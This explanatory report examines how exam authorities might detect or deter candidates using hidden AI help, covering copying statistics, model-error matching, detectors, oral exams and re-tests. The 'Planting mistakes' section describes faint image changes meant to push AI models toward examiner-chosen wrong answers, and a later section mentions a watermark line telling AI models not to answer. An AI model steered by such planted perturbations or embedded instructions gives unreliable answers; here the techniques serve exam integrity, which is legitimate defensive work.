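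z = (M − E) / √(Σ p(1 − p))

M is the number of matching answers, E is the expected number, and p is now the chance of a match on each question. Such an index reliably detects only extensive copying. In a 1997 simulation by the psychometrician James Wollack, one index worked well only when candidates copied at least 20% of an 80-question test (16 questions) or 30% of a 40-question test (12 questions), according to *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (Topaz and Bahl, 2026). Someone who needed only a few extra answers to pass a bar exam would probably go undetected.

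Comparing every candidate with every other also produces matches by chance. The CSAT's 550,000 candidates form about 151 billion pairs. If every pair shared 20 wrong answers, a match with a probability of 1.6 in a billion would still occur about 240 times. Authorities therefore usually wait until they suspect cheating before comparing answer sheets, as American bar examiners do when they ask NCBE for a comparison.

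Uçar and Doğan (2026), in *Detecting suspicious persons in multiple-choice tests*, simulated a method that first identifies individuals with unusual answers, then compares them only with the candidates sitting next to them or in front. The best combination of statistics raised fewer false alarms than comparing papers without the first step. They also argue that one statistic is often not enough. An AI model does not sit the exam, however, so the authority has to obtain the model's answers itself to compare them with a candidate's.

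### Sharing a model's mistakes

After the exam, the authority can give the paper to the leading AI models and look for candidates who made the same mistakes as the models. This takes one comparison per candidate for each model, far fewer than comparing every pair of candidates.

Suppose a model gets ten questions wrong, and on each of them 15% of comparable candidates choose the same wrong option. The number of matches for an honest candidate then follows the same kind of formula as before, with N = 10 and p = 0.15. The probability of eight or more matches is

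45 × 0.15⁸ × 0.85² + 10 × 0.15⁹ × 0.85 + 0.15¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000087

An honest candidate has a less than one in 100,000 chance of matching the model this closely, so among 550,000 candidates, about five honest people would do so. If 50 candidates had copied the model throughout, those five would be a small minority of the people flagged. If nobody had copied it, they would be the only people flagged, and the same tiny probability would still sound damning at their disciplinary hearings.

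The result also depends heavily on the 15% rate. Weak candidates choose tempting wrong options more often, and if their rate is 30%, the probability of eight matches rises to about 0.0016, more than 180 times as high. The calculation also assumes that an honest candidate's mistakes are independent, but someone who misunderstood one topic could match the model on several related questions. An authority therefore has to compare each suspect with candidates of similar ability and, preferably, similar schooling.

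Matching errors become weaker evidence of AI use as models improve. If the model gets only two questions wrong, 2.25% of honest candidates will match both mistakes, or about 12,400 people at the CSAT. If it gets everything right, there are no mistakes to match. Lewis and Thayer (1998) made the same point about copying from people in *The Power of the K-Index (or PMIR) to Detect Copying*. Checking for matching errors cannot detect copying from a perfect paper and has little chance of detecting copying from one with few mistakes. Tencent's Yuanbao has already got full marks on the 2026 gaokao mathematics paper.

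The authority also has to find the right model. A chatbot can give different answers to the same question on different attempts, and companies change their models without much notice. Testing more models makes it more likely that the authority includes the one a cheating candidate used, but each extra model produces more coincidental matches. The authority could instead look for groups of candidates with identical answers to the whole paper. *A Statistical Procedure for Testing Unusually Frequent Exactly Matching Responses*, published by ETS in 2017, provides a test for this, designed for answer keys that spread by phone. The test could expose several users of one imperfect model, but it can't distinguish cheating candidates from honest ones when their papers are perfect.

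### Planting mistakes for the model to make

Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, try to restore the signal by making models err. They add faint changes to the pictures in multiple-choice questions. The changes are meant to leave the question the same for a student but push an AI model toward a wrong answer that the examiner has chosen in advance. The evidence from the whole test is then

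L = Σ [Y ln(p / q) + (1 − Y) ln((1 − p) / (1 − q))]

Y is 1 if the student gave the planted answer and 0 otherwise, p is the probability that the model gives it, and q is the probability that an honest student does. If p is 90% and q is 10%, each planted answer the student gives adds 2.2 to L, and any other answer subtracts 2.2. The examiner flags a student whose L exceeds a threshold.

Braun and colleagues calculated that a 20-question assignment would catch at least 95% of students who copied from any of three leading models, and would flag fewer than 8 in 10,000 honest ones. The calculation used real answers from the models but hypothetical honest students, and five researchers estimated how often those students would choose the planted answers. When Braun and colleagues instead assumed that half of honest students would choose each planted answer, the false positive rate rose to about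 one in 50. The assignment also worked badly for two models they had not designed it for. Catching 95% of the people copying from one of them, GPT-5.4, would mean flagging about 26% of honest students.

Braun and colleagues intended their method for homework, and it would be hard to use in a national exam. The candidate would photograph a printed page, and the printer and the hidden camera might both blur the faint changes. The models also gave the planted answer on only about 2 to 8% of the questions, depending on the question set, so examiners would need a large stock of questions to find 20 that worked. The biggest problem is secrecy, because examiners would have to test each question by sending it to the AI companies 30 times before the exam. South Korea isolates its question writers for 40 days to keep exam questions secret.

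### Response times

A computer-based exam can record how long a candidate spends on each question. Times vary a lot between people, so the usual approach takes logarithms and allows for the candidate's general speed:

z = (ln t − m) / s

An answer's speed can be scored as z = (ln t − m) / s, where t is the time the candidate took, m is the expected logarithm of the time for that person on that question, and s is the normal spread of that logarithm. If a question should take a candidate about 90 seconds and s is 0.4, an answer after 25 seconds gives a z of −3.2. A fast correct answer to a hard question suggests that the candidate had seen the question before.

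Help from an AI model might produce a different pattern, because a candidate who waits for a device to return each answer could spend about as long on an easy question as on a hard one. Uçar and Doğan say that researchers still disagree about the best way to combine response times with answers, and they left times out of their own simulation. The gaokao, the Enem and the CSAT are mainly paper exams, so authorities have no response times to analyze. The NextGen bar exam runs on laptops, so this method suits it better.

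### Sudden gains between sittings

If a candidate takes an exam twice, the authority can ask whether the second score is too good. The simplest version compares the gain with the normal variation between two sittings:

z = (S₂ − S₁ − g) / (√2 × τ)

S₁ and S₂ are the two scores, g is the average gain of similar candidates, and τ is how much one person's score typically varies from day to day. Topaz and Bahl assume a τ of 7 points on a 100-point scale for a university exam, so the difference between two sittings typically varies by about 10 points. A candidate who gains 30 points more than similar candidates then has a z of 3.0. About 12 honest candidates in 10,000 would do that by luck, and others would do it by studying harder than everyone else. Candidates who were ill the first time also tend to gain a lot.

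Topaz and Bahl applied the same reasoning to a whole class at Brown University in the United States. In spring 2026 an economics professor, Roberto Serrano, let students take a midterm at home, and they averaged 96 out of 100. He then announced a supervised final. Of the 86 students, 27 dropped the course or skipped the final, and the 59 who took it averaged about 49. Serrano publicly concluded that at least 50 students had used AI without permission.

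Other people blamed nerves or a harder final. Either would lower everyone's score, but good students should still have done better than weak ones. Topaz and Bahl estimated that the correlation between scores on the two exams should then have been between 0.4 and 0.7, but it was 0.06. Individual score changes also varied about twice as much as they would have from nerves or a harder final. Among thousands of simulated honest classes, almost none resembled the real one as long as both exams measured much the same ability.

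This is strong evidence that the midterm scores had almost nothing to do with what the same students could do under supervision. It doesn't prove that AI was the reason, because a final that tested quite different skills would produce the same pattern. It also doesn't show which students used AI. The 59 could include an honest student who had a terrible day, so Topaz and Bahl refuse to rank them by suspicion.

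National exams could use this kind of analysis to check a test center where scores suddenly rise, but it would not reveal one candidate with smart glasses among thousands of honest ones.

### Why most flagged candidates may be honest

Suppose that 0.1% of 550,000 candidates cheat, and that a statistical test has 90% sensitivity and a 0.5% false positive rate. There are 550 cheats, and the test flags 495 of them. It also flags 0.5% of the 549,450 honest candidates, or about 2,747 people. Only 495 of the 3,242 flagged candidates, roughly 15%, are guilty. The general formula, known as Bayes' rule, is

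share of flagged candidates who cheated = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of all candidates who cheat, s is the sensitivity and f is the false positive rate. The same test looks much better where cheating is common:

| Share of candidates who cheat | Cheats flagged | Honest candidates flagged | Share of flagged who cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 495 | 2,747 | 15% |
| 1% | 4,950 | 2,723 | 65% |
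| 5% | 24,750 | 2,613 | 90% |

Nobody knows which row describes a real exam. Braun and colleagues assume that 1% or 5% of students copy, which seems reasonable for homework. At 1%, they calculate that at least 93% of the students their method flags would have copied. If only 0.1% of students copied, the figure would be about 57% with the same error rates.

For 95% of flagged candidates in the first row to be guilty, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 21,000. Adding a second check is more realistic. A second test with the same error rates and independent mistakes would leave about 446 cheats and 14 honest people flagged. But two statistics calculated from the same answers are unlikely to be independent, since an honest student with an unusual education may look odd on both. Phone records or video from the exam room are a much better second check, and South Korea's review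 of 528 qualifications, which starts with high scorers, will need one.

### Can anyone recognize an AI-written essay?

Essays contain far more information than multiple-choice answers, but tools for analyzing them have a mixed record. AI-text detectors typically estimate how predictable the wording is or compare it with patterns from known human and AI texts. Debora Weber-Wulff and colleagues tested 14 detectors in 2023. According to Topaz and Bahl, overall accuracy was below 80%, and the detectors missed about half of the AI-written texts that a person had edited or a program had paraphrased.

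Another experiment from 2023 found that detectors were biased against non-native English writers. Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for the TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. On average, the detectors wrongly attributed 61.3% of these essays to AI, but they made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth graders. Learners tend to use a smaller vocabulary and safer phrases, which makes their writing more predictable. The detectors of that time would have been too unreliable to use on the English essays in the gaokao, where nearly every candidate is a non-native writer.

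Detectors have since improved. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago found in 2025 that the best commercial detector they tested almost never mistook human writing for AI writing, or the reverse. Mike Van Vlasselaer and colleagues compared four tools in 2026 on 160 documents of known origin, a quarter of them written by people. Topaz and Bahl report that false positives were rare and that one tool did well even on disguised AI text. Van Vlasselaer and colleagues still advised against relying on a detector alone for decisions with serious consequences.

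That caution is sensible because the test included only 40 human-written documents. A tool could flag none of them and still have a real false positive rate of 7%. Even at a rate of 0.5%, a tool would wrongly flag about 17,000 of the 3.4 million candidates who sat the first day of the 2026 Enem, which includes the essay.

Human markers are bad at spotting AI-written answers when they aren't looking for them. In a 2024 study at the University of Reading in England, Peter Scarfe and colleagues submitted answers written entirely by GPT-4 to real take-home psychology exams, under the names of 33 invented students. The markers, who did not know about the study, raised no concern about 94% of the AI submissions and on average gave them marks half a grade boundary above those of real students.

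Practice with AI makes people much better at recognising its writing. Jenna Russell and colleagues reported in 2025 that five people who often used AI for their own writing, deciding by majority vote, misjudged only one of 300 articles as human or AI-written. They did well even when a model had paraphrased the text. An exam authority could recruit such people, but a marker with hundreds of scripts would have less time for each one than someone judging articles for a study.

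Most of these tests leave out a difficulty that arises in exam halls. Candidates in the gaokao, the Enem and Fuvest's second phase write by hand, but a detector needs typed text. Someone has to transcribe the essay first, and any misread words change the evidence. A candidate copying from a small display under time pressure will also shorten sentences and swap words, perhaps without meaning to. These small changes affect detection, which relies on word choice, more than they affect the marks, which depend largely on ideas and structure. Watermarks, hidden patterns that an AI company can build into its model's wording, also weaken when someone rewrites the text, according to Braun and colleagues.

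Content can be a better clue. At Brown, many midterm papers proved one result with the same convoluted argument, although a short direct proof was standard. When Serrano asked ChatGPT, it gave the same argument. Material from outside the course, which turned up in the Hong Kong experiment, is a similar clue. These clues have the same innocent explanations as mistakes that match a model's. Students may have had the same tutor or studied together, and some study partners at Brown did hand in nearly identical papers.

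### An inquiry, a re-sit or a penalty

A suspicious score is a good reason to open an inquiry. Without accusing the candidate, the authority can check the seating plan, watch the video and ask phone or AI companies for records before they delete them. Baek writes that NCBE can also help American states withhold a score while they investigate. An authority with 3,242 flagged candidates would do best to start with the few whose results are most extreme.

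A re-sit makes sense when the authority has good reason to distrust a score but can't show why it is wrong. Serrano took a similar approach with his whole class when he threw out the midterm, so he didn't have to decide who had cheated. A candidate's scores on two honest sittings can easily differ by 10 points, so a modest drop proves little, but a fall from the top of the country to below the pass mark would be hard to explain. Re-sits are easier to arrange for licensing exams than for entrance exams, because a lawyer can start work a few months late but a university may have filled its places by then. The authority should pay for the re-sit, since most of those called back could be innocent.

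Topaz and Bahl say that score patterns alone can't justify sanctions against any student, and the numbers above support this. Linking a particular person to the cheating requires other evidence, such as a device, a confession or a photograph of the question in a company's records.

Answers can still be strong evidence when investigators have the source that the candidate copied. In the Ontario licensing case, that source was a leaked answer key. With AI, it would be the answers that a chatbot sent to the candidate's account during the exam. If the chatbot's company still had them, comparing them with the candidate's paper could settle the case, even if every answer were right.

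## Can an exam be designed so that hidden help is worth less?

Exam design can partly reduce the value of hidden help. A body that licenses professionals can watch candidates do the job, and a hidden device helps much less over months of supervised work than in one day of questions. Exams that rank hundreds of thousands of people are harder to redesign, because the formats that resist AI best take a lot of examiners' time or give less reliable scores. South Korea is considering several new formats, and two of them, AI-proof papers and essay questions, would probably help least.

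### Papers that AI cannot read or solve

A South Korean government task force wants to develop exam papers that AI cannot solve, Electronic Times reported on November 24, 2026. Wikitree's *내년 수능 때는 재난 문자 안 간다* (2026) describes the leading idea, a watermark on the CSAT paper. The watermark might be a line of text telling an AI model not to answer, or a pattern invisible to people that confuses image recognition. The government may try this in a mock exam in 2027, though the education ministry says it has not decided anything. Officials are leaning against using the emergency alerts again.

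Two Spanish mathematics teachers, Molina Legaz and Molina Cánovas, gave exam questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, DeepSeek and Gemini for *Prevenir el uso de la IA en exámenes*, a paper for a conference in November 2025. The models solved them easily from a photograph. The teachers then tried untidy handwriting, decorative fonts, watermarks and background grids to make the questions harder for the models to read, but none of these worked reliably. The models sometimes misread a sign or a character but still understood the question.

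A hidden camera would have had more trouble than the teachers did, because they sent clean screenshots from a computer. They were more hopeful about a layout that puts a question on one page and its data table on another, which forces a cheat to take several photographs. The glasses in the Hong Kong experiment lost marks in a similar way. But honest candidates also lose time turning pages, and the layout helps only until cameras and software improve.

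Questions meant to be too hard for AI do not stay too hard for long. In March 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, released ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that people can solve but on which the leading models scored in the low single digits. By December, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was solving more than half. Similarly, GPT-4o failed the gaokao's mathematics paper in 2024, and Yuanbao answered it perfectly two years later. South Korea would have to design a paper that is too hard for models its question writers have never seen.

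Very hard questions also measure most students badly. In the scoring model that Brazil uses for the Enem, a candidate whose ability is two units below a question's difficulty has a 24% chance of answering correctly if the question's discrimination parameter (*a*) is 1.5 and the chance of guessing correctly is 20%. That is barely better than guessing. An exam full of such questions would separate a few brilliant students from everyone else but give universities little information about the rest.

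A watermark designed to make AI models refuse to answer is a little more promising, because it doesn't depend on the model being weak. But it works only if AI companies choose to support it, and it may not work on a model running on the candidate's own phone.

### Shuffled questions and several versions

Many exams already give neighboring candidates different papers. Inep prints the Enem in several colors, with the same questions in a different order in each, and the CSAT comes in odd- and even-numbered forms. This is cheap, and it works well against a candidate who looks at the next desk or receives a list of answers that someone else prepared. It has no effect on a candidate who photographs his own paper, because the model answers the version in the photo.

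Versions with different questions help against question theft. The ABA Journal reports that NCBE would like to let candidates sit the bar exam within a testing window, as they already do for its professional responsibility exam. Someone who sits on Monday could then pass questions to someone who sits on Friday, so NCBE says it would need multiple versions and many more questions. Ten versions of a 200-question test with no questions in common would take 2,000 questions. NCBE would have to try out each question and adjust the scores so that candidates who got a harder version weren't disadvantaged.

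Producing several forms of an exam takes a lot of work and does not protect against a candidate working alone with an AI model. An authority that has several forms for other reasons should keep them, but should not count them as a defense against AI.

### Essay questions

Since the CSAT scandal, some South Korean politicians have turned to essay questions. Segye Ilbo reports that Ahn Min-seok, the education superintendent of Gyeonggi province, wrote on his blog three days after the exam that the multiple-choice CSAT had reached the end of its life. According to Newspim, President Lee Jae-myung's order to overhaul national exams revived interest in written answers as a remedy for AI cheating.

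Essay questions seem unlikely to make hidden help worth much less. Han, the tax accountant candidate, scored 663 out of 800 in a written stage, and the man detained over Hanyang University's entrance exam has reportedly admitted misconduct in two other universities' essay exams. A candidate copying an essay from a device has to take in several hundred words while proctors walk past, whereas a multiple-choice answer is a single number. The extra time raises the risk of being caught, but the model's essay will probably still be good.

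The plan for essays in the CSAT predates the scandal. On August 5 the National Education Commission, which plans long-term education policy, told the president that it would consider essay questions and fixed grading standards in every CSAT subject, according to iNews24. It expects to settle the plan around March 2027. Students now need to be in the top 4% to get the highest grade in most subjects. With fixed standards, everyone above a set score would get it.

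Fixed standards would ease the competition between students, as the commission intends, but would also make cheating easier to hide. English is already graded this way, and its highest grade starts at 90 out of 100. A student who would score 86 alone needs hidden help on only two questions to reach it, much like a law graduate just below the pass mark. The universities would still have too few places, so they would need another way to choose between the many students with top grades.

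The main dispute is over marking. If every candidate wrote three answers and two people spent five minutes each on every answer, marking would take 275,000 hours, whereas machines can now score most of the exam. Segye Ilbo reports that officials hope AI marking would make the results consistent, while critics worry about errors, who would be accountable for them, and families buying more private tutoring.

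### Questioning candidates aloud

In an oral exam, the examiner can ask follow-up questions. A candidate who memorized an answer or read it off a lens has to explain it and apply it to a changed example within a few seconds. Hidden help is still possible in principle, but the candidate would have to follow it while talking sensibly to an examiner who is watching closely from a meter away.

The usual objection is the examiner time required. Having two examiners spend 20 minutes with each of 550,000 candidates would take about 367,000 examiner-hours (550,000 × 2 × ⅓). The Asia Business Daily's *Rise in Regional Medical Doctor Program and Retakers* gives the timetable for the 2026 CSAT, with marking from November 20 and scores on December 11. An examiner working six hours a day for those 15 working days would contribute 90 hours, so the job would take about 4,100 examiners. This is less forbidding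 than the total hours suggest, since the CSAT had about 75,000 proctors.

France runs an oral exam on this scale every summer. More than half a million candidates take the Grand oral, part of the baccalauréat since 2021, and each spends 20 minutes with two teachers. Italy's school-leaving exam also ends with an oral, for a similar number of candidates. In 2025 some Italian students who already had enough points to pass stayed silent in theirs as a protest, and the government responded with a rule that, from 2026, fails anyone who does this.

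Neither France nor Italy relies on these orals to rank university applicants. France's Grand oral counts for a tenth of the mark in the general baccalauréat and takes place after universities have started sending out offers. In Italy, more than 99% of candidates passed the whole exam in 2025. The two countries' experience shows that a country can organize half a million orals, but it is poor evidence that the marks could decide who studies medicine.

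The reason for doubt is reliability. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of a test after a change in its length:

r′ = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here *r* is the present reliability and *k* is the new length divided by the old one. If an authority halves the length of a written exam with a reliability of 0.90, the reliability falls to 0.45 / 0.55, or about 0.82.

| Length of the exam | Reliability |
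|---|---|
| Double | 0.95 |
| Full | 0.90 |
| Half | 0.82 |
| A quarter | 0.69 |

The Spearman-Brown formula also applies to oral exams. In a 2005 review of assessment in medicine, Cees van der Vleuten and Lambert Schuwirth put the reliability of a one-hour oral exam at about 0.50, against 0.62 for an hour of multiple choice. By that formula, a 20-minute oral would have a reliability of only 0.25. Reaching 0.90 would take nine hours of oral examining per candidate, or 9.9 million examiner-hours for the CSAT, 27 times the first estimate. Multiple choice would reach 0.90 in about five and a half hours and could be marked by machine.

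These figures come from medical training and are two decades old, so the exact numbers would differ for a school exam. Still, they suggest that the problem with oral exams is mainly staffing. An hour of talking is only somewhat less informative than an hour of multiple choice, but it takes two skilled people to examine each candidate.

Oral exams have other weaknesses for ranking candidates. Examiners see and hear the candidates, so marking can't be anonymous, and 4,100 examiners will not all be equally strict. Over three weeks, candidates would also tell their friends what came up.

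An oral exam makes much more sense as a check on a written score than as a replacement for it. Examiners then only have to decide whether the candidate could plausibly have written the paper, and they can concentrate on those with the most to gain.

| Who takes a 20-minute oral with two examiners | Candidates | Examiner-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone at the CSAT | 550,000 | 367,000 |
| The top 4% | 22,000 | 14,700 |
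| 3,000 people with offers from the most competitive courses | 3,000 | 2,000 |

South Korea's tax accountants have already adopted something like this. On November 18, the day after police questioned Han, Edaily reported that their professional association was adding group discussions and oral interviews to the training of new tax accountants. Trainees who fall short can't register. There are few enough trainees to make this affordable, but the association represents working tax accountants, who benefit when fewer people join the profession, so someone outside the association should set the standard.

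### Testing the top scorers again

A short supervised re-test costs less than an oral exam because a couple of proctors can watch a whole room. It would also have helped the South Korean exam agency in November. After checking how the tax accountant exam was run and scored, the agency said on November 13 it had found no evidence against Han, according to iNews24. Four proctors had noticed nothing either, though he sat in the second row in the first stage and the front row in the second. Han confessed two days after the agency's announcement. Without his confession, the agency would have had no way to test his remarkable score.

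Suppose an exam has an average of 50, a standard deviation of 15 and a reliability of 0.90, and the authority has a candidate who scored 95 take a second test a quarter as long. An honest candidate with that score probably had some luck the first time, so she should expect about 90 on the second test. Because that test is short, her score has a standard deviation of about 10.5 points around that figure. Only about one honest candidate in 740 would score below 59, while a candidate who would average 40 without help would almost always do so.

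The re-test is far worse at catching a strong candidate who used help on a few questions. If her honest score would have been 85 and AI lifted it to 95, she will score about 85 on the re-test, which will look normal. Jia and Li's findings on elite colleges suggest that those ten points could matter a lot to her. Re-testing top scorers is also almost useless in a licensing exam, where a sensible cheat aims just above the pass mark. A licensing body would do better to re-test a random sample of everyone who passed.

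Among 1,000 honest people called back, one or two would still score below 59 because of bad luck or a bad morning. A low score should therefore lead to another test or an oral exam before any penalty.

ACT, which runs one of the two big American college admission tests, has long offered a free private re-test to students whose scores it questions. Universities sometimes consider re-testing a whole class. In 2025 Seoul National University discussed canceling the results of an on-campus statistics exam and making students retake it after some had used AI, according to Times Higher Education's *Mass cheating case exposes South Korea's assessment crisis*.

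For a national entrance exam, the re-test rule has to exist before the exam. Candidates would need to know the re-test date in advance, and at the CSAT it would have to fall within the three weeks before scores come out. If an agency invented a re-test for one suspected candidate, it would look like a punishment and would probably end up in court.

### Several exams instead of one

If an entrance decision rests on three exams, a cheat has to get a device into three rooms. If each exam had an independent 20% chance of catching someone with a device, the three together would catch 49% (1 − 0.8³). That figure is too optimistic because someone whose equipment passes one inspection will probably pass the next, and Han got through three sittings. Spreading the exam out also gives the authority several scores to compare, so a student whose score jumps on one of them stands out.

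Since the 1990s, the University of Brasília has admitted some of its students through exams taken in each of the three years of secondary school. The state of São Paulo runs a similar scheme, the Provão Paulista, for some places at its public universities. Both use supervised exams, so the marks stay comparable.

Splitting an exam doesn't have to make it less reliable, since by the Spearman-Brown formula two half-length papers are together as reliable as one full-length paper. Holding them on separate days also reduces the effect of an illness or a bad night. But splitting requires a second set of questions and a second round of searches, and teenagers would face high stakes for three years instead of one.

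The value of hidden help also depends on how the authority combines results. Zhejiang province lets gaokao candidates take the foreign language exam twice and keep the better mark. This helps a student who was ill for one sitting, but it also gives a cheat two attempts, only one of which has to succeed. Averaging the two marks would reduce the gain from cheating in one sitting, but it would also lower the ill student's result.

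School grades are the other way to spread the evidence, but they are more vulnerable. Students may do some of the work unsupervised at home, and teachers may feel pressure from parents when grading. An academic told Times Higher Education that assessing students throughout a course is also hard in large classes.

### Practical tasks and supervised practice

In licensing exams, unlike entrance exams, examiners can watch candidates do the work. England's exam for solicitors, the SQE, has a first stage of 360 multiple-choice questions and a second stage of sixteen practical legal exercises. Four of these are oral exercises in which candidates interview a client or argue a case in front of an assessor. Candidates also need two years of work experience. In 2025 the multiple-choice stage cost about £1,900 and the practical stage about £3,000.

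Practical exams are expensive enough that some exam bodies have dropped them. Until 2020, medical students in the United States had to examine actors who played patients at one of five test centers, and pay about $1,300 plus travel. Nearly all American students passed. The organizers suspended the exam during the pandemic and abolished it in January 2021.

Oregon lets law graduates skip the bar exam. Its Supreme Court approved the alternative, the Supervised Practice Portfolio Examination, in 2023. A graduate works for 675 hours, about 17 weeks, under an experienced lawyer, and leads at least two client interviews or counseling sessions and two negotiations. The graduate submits a portfolio that includes at least eight pieces of legal writing, and the state's bar examiners grade it.

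Graduates can use AI on the written part of the portfolio, since lawyers use it to draft documents and a supervisor can't always tell which sentences a graduate wrote. But a graduate who understands nothing will struggle in front of a client while the supervisor listens. Hiding that ignorance from an experienced colleague for 17 weeks is much harder than hiding it in a two-day exam, and someone who managed it would know a fair amount of law by the end.

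The best evidence on whether lawyers need a bar exam comes from four American states that let graduates of their own law schools skip it until the 1980s. In *Does the Bar Exam Protect the Public?* (2021), Kyle Rozema compared these lawyers with lawyers who had passed the exam. The two groups received public disciplinary sanctions at similar rates during their first decade of practice. After that, lawyers who had passed the exam were sanctioned slightly less often, and the gap was larger after two decades. Sanctions are a crude measure of competence, since most bad legal advice never leads to one. Still, the result suggests that skipping the exam does limited harm in the short run, and Oregon also requires months of supervised work from those who skip it.

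Supervision is the main expense. An Oregon supervisor who spends one hour on a graduate for every ten the graduate works would spend about 68 hours on each graduate. At that rate, supervising the 50,000 people who have taken an American bar exam at one time would take 3.4 million hours of lawyers' time, though firms would provide some of that as training anyway. Graduates with good connections can also find a willing supervisor more easily, and the supervisor may want to keep a useful employee.

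South Korea may try something similar. Wikitree quotes an official who said the age of multiple-choice knowledge questions was ending and described practical assessments in which firms or existing license holders judge candidates as apprentices. The government is considering these for some national qualifications and public-sector hiring exams. They would suit electricians and fire-protection engineers well. But in a profession where established members earn more when there are fewer of them, letting them control entry seems unwise unless an independent examiner makes the final decision.

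### Letting candidates use AI

If an exam permits AI, examiners don't have to look for hidden use of it. In 2025, Denmark announced a trial of this approach for the 2026 oral English exam. Upper secondary students at participating schools would get an hour to prepare with any tools they liked, including generative AI, and then talk to an examiner. The examiner would assess the conversation, so students couldn't simply hand over what the model wrote.

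A written exam taken with AI would be much harder to use for ranking, because the help makes candidates' scores more alike. Suppose that without AI, true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and random error has a standard deviation of 5. The reliability is 225 / (225 + 25), or 0.90. If everyone uses a model that gets most questions right, the standard deviation of true scores might shrink to 5 points. With the same random error, reliability falls to 25 / (25 + 25), or 0.50. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the exam would have to be nine times as long to get back to 0.90.

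Examiners could set harder tasks that leave more room for people to differ. For a lawyer or an accountant, spotting a model's mistakes is also part of the job. But a task that a model can't finish this year may be easy for it next year, as with the AI-proof papers. Everyone would also need the same model, since a student who paid for a better one would have an unfair advantage.

A licensing body could sensibly add a section that allows AI to an exam, alongside one that doesn't. But on the gaokao or the CSAT, a paper that allowed AI would mostly rank candidates by luck.

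### Is the written exam finished?

Ulrich Speidel, a computer scientist at the University of Auckland, expects "checkmate" for exams once smart glasses shrink to contact lenses. Thomas Corbin of Deakin University told Times Higher Education that this point has already passed, since earbuds and other devices can also connect to AI. In *Talk is cheap* (2025), Corbin, Phillip Dawson and Danny Liu argued that rules about AI achieve little when students can ignore them. In their view, universities have to change the assessment itself, for example by making students discuss their work in person.

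*AI-Assisted Devices in University Written Examinations* adds the moral argument that an institution that certifies competence has a duty to make sure its certificates are true, so it can't leave the matter to detectors. This argument is strongest for licensing exams, because a client has only the certificate to judge a lawyer by. Corbin's preferred question, what a university wants to claim about its graduates' abilities, also fits a license much better than an entrance exam, which mainly decides who gets a place.

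The preprint also claims that the certificate fails for the whole cohort, which goes too far. If 1% of the people who pass an exam cheated, 99% of the certificates are still accurate, and an employer would learn a great deal from them. How badly the exam has failed depends on how many people cheat, which nobody knows. The preprint cites research by Birks and Clare (2023), who found more misconduct in take-home and unsupervised work than in supervised exams, so a university that replaced exams with coursework could easily increase cheating.

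People who defend written exams point to fairness and cost. Everybody answers the same questions, markers who don't know candidates' names have little room for favoritism, and results for half a million people arrive in weeks. These advantages matter most for ranking, where a small bias in one examiner's marks can deny somebody a place. They matter less for licensing, where a candidate judged unfairly can appeal or try again without displacing anyone. In South Korea, Newspim reported the view that exam security and exam reform are separate questions. The timing supports this view, because the essay plan had reached the president months before Han became publicly known.

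Others argue that the exams test the wrong skills, however secure they are. Kim (2026), in *South Korea risks winning the AI cheating battle*, asks whether the country's exams reward what its economy will need. Officials have similarly complained that the CSAT's English section doesn't test the English people actually use, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's infamously difficult CSAT English section to get AI makeover*.

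For an entrance exam, this is a good argument about what millions of teenagers should spend their school years learning, but a new syllabus would be just as vulnerable to a hidden camera as the old one. For a licensing exam, the argument bears directly on validity. If lawyers now do their research and drafting with AI, an exam taken without it measures only part of the job. That part still matters, because a lawyer who doesn't know the law can't tell when the AI's answer is wrong.

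## What do the checks cost honest candidates?

Most checks take an honest candidate a few seconds and cause some worry. A few people suffer far more, such as the candidate who forgets a phone in a bag and loses a year. Harsher penalties make such mistakes more damaging, and research on deterrence suggests that these penalties prevent little cheating unless proctors also catch more cheats.

### Thick frames and late rules

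By mid-October 2026, about a month before the CSAT, South Korea's education ministry planned to inspect candidates' glasses before every session of the exam, according to Jung's *AI glasses raise cheating fears ahead of CSAT, putting teachers under pressure* (2026). Ilyo Shinmun's *“AI 안경으로 의심받을라”* (2026) describes a parent who decided to replace a daughter's glasses before the exam to avoid suspicion. A high school senior who wore ordinary horn-rimmed glasses feared being falsely suspected and had heard of others switching to metal frames, according to Park's *Students take Korea's biggest college exam amid AI cheating fears* (2026).

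The inspection took three to five seconds per candidate, as 신, 고 and colleagues (2026) report in *안경 벗어 책상 위에…학생 1명당 검사 3~5초 걸려*. Even with a check before all five periods, that is less than half a minute a day. But such quick checks may not find much. In 이's *교사 82% “수능 AI 안경 식별 불가”* (2026), 82% of secondary school teachers said AI glasses would be hard to identify, and they feared complaints from candidates they suspected by mistake. Families were also buying new glasses to satisfy the inspectors.

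Other rules came much later. The government announced the stickers for shirt buttons two days before the exam. The next day it said candidates could bring only pencils and promised to supply other stationery, according to The Korea Times' *Additional disaster alert planned during CSAT to catch AI-assisted cheaters* (2026). Another senior told Park that the rules kept changing and he didn't know what to pack. Press reports also disagreed about the penalty for AI glasses. Jung reported a one-year ban, while 홍 (2026), in *AI 스마트안경 부정행위 막으려... 전국 수능 시험장 1312곳에 전담요원 배치*, reported three years.

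Most of this confusion was avoidable, because supervisors had caught people wearing AI glasses in other South Korean exams in May. According to iNews24, a candidates' group also claims that most schools never used the button stickers. The group was campaigning for the minister to resign, so its claim needs checking. If it is true, many candidates changed their clothes unnecessarily.

### Devices that people need

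Some people's only prescription glasses are smart glasses. An American school district's testing notice, *Smart Glasses*, lets such students either sit the test without glasses or reschedule. Rescheduling is reasonable for a school test but doesn't work for the gaokao or the CSAT, which candidates can sit only once a year, so a national authority has to warn people early enough to buy an ordinary pair.

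Candidates who wear prescription smart glasses can switch to ordinary ones, which correct sight just as well. Glasses that caption speech for people with hearing loss are harder to replace, and they use much the same hardware as a cheat would. Exam authorities can solve most of this problem in written exams by printing the spoken instructions, but listening tests need a separate arrangement.

Exam officials can't safely or fairly make candidates leave hearing aids or glucose monitors outside the exam room. Many hearing aids connect to phones by Bluetooth, and a continuous glucose monitor sends readings from a skin sensor to a phone or separate reader by short-range radio, so a radio detector may react to either device. The monitor also sounds an alarm when blood sugar falls dangerously low. Brazil's Enem exempts the sounds of devices that people with diabetes need, but a candidate who reads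 the sensor on a phone still needs somebody to hold that phone within earshot.
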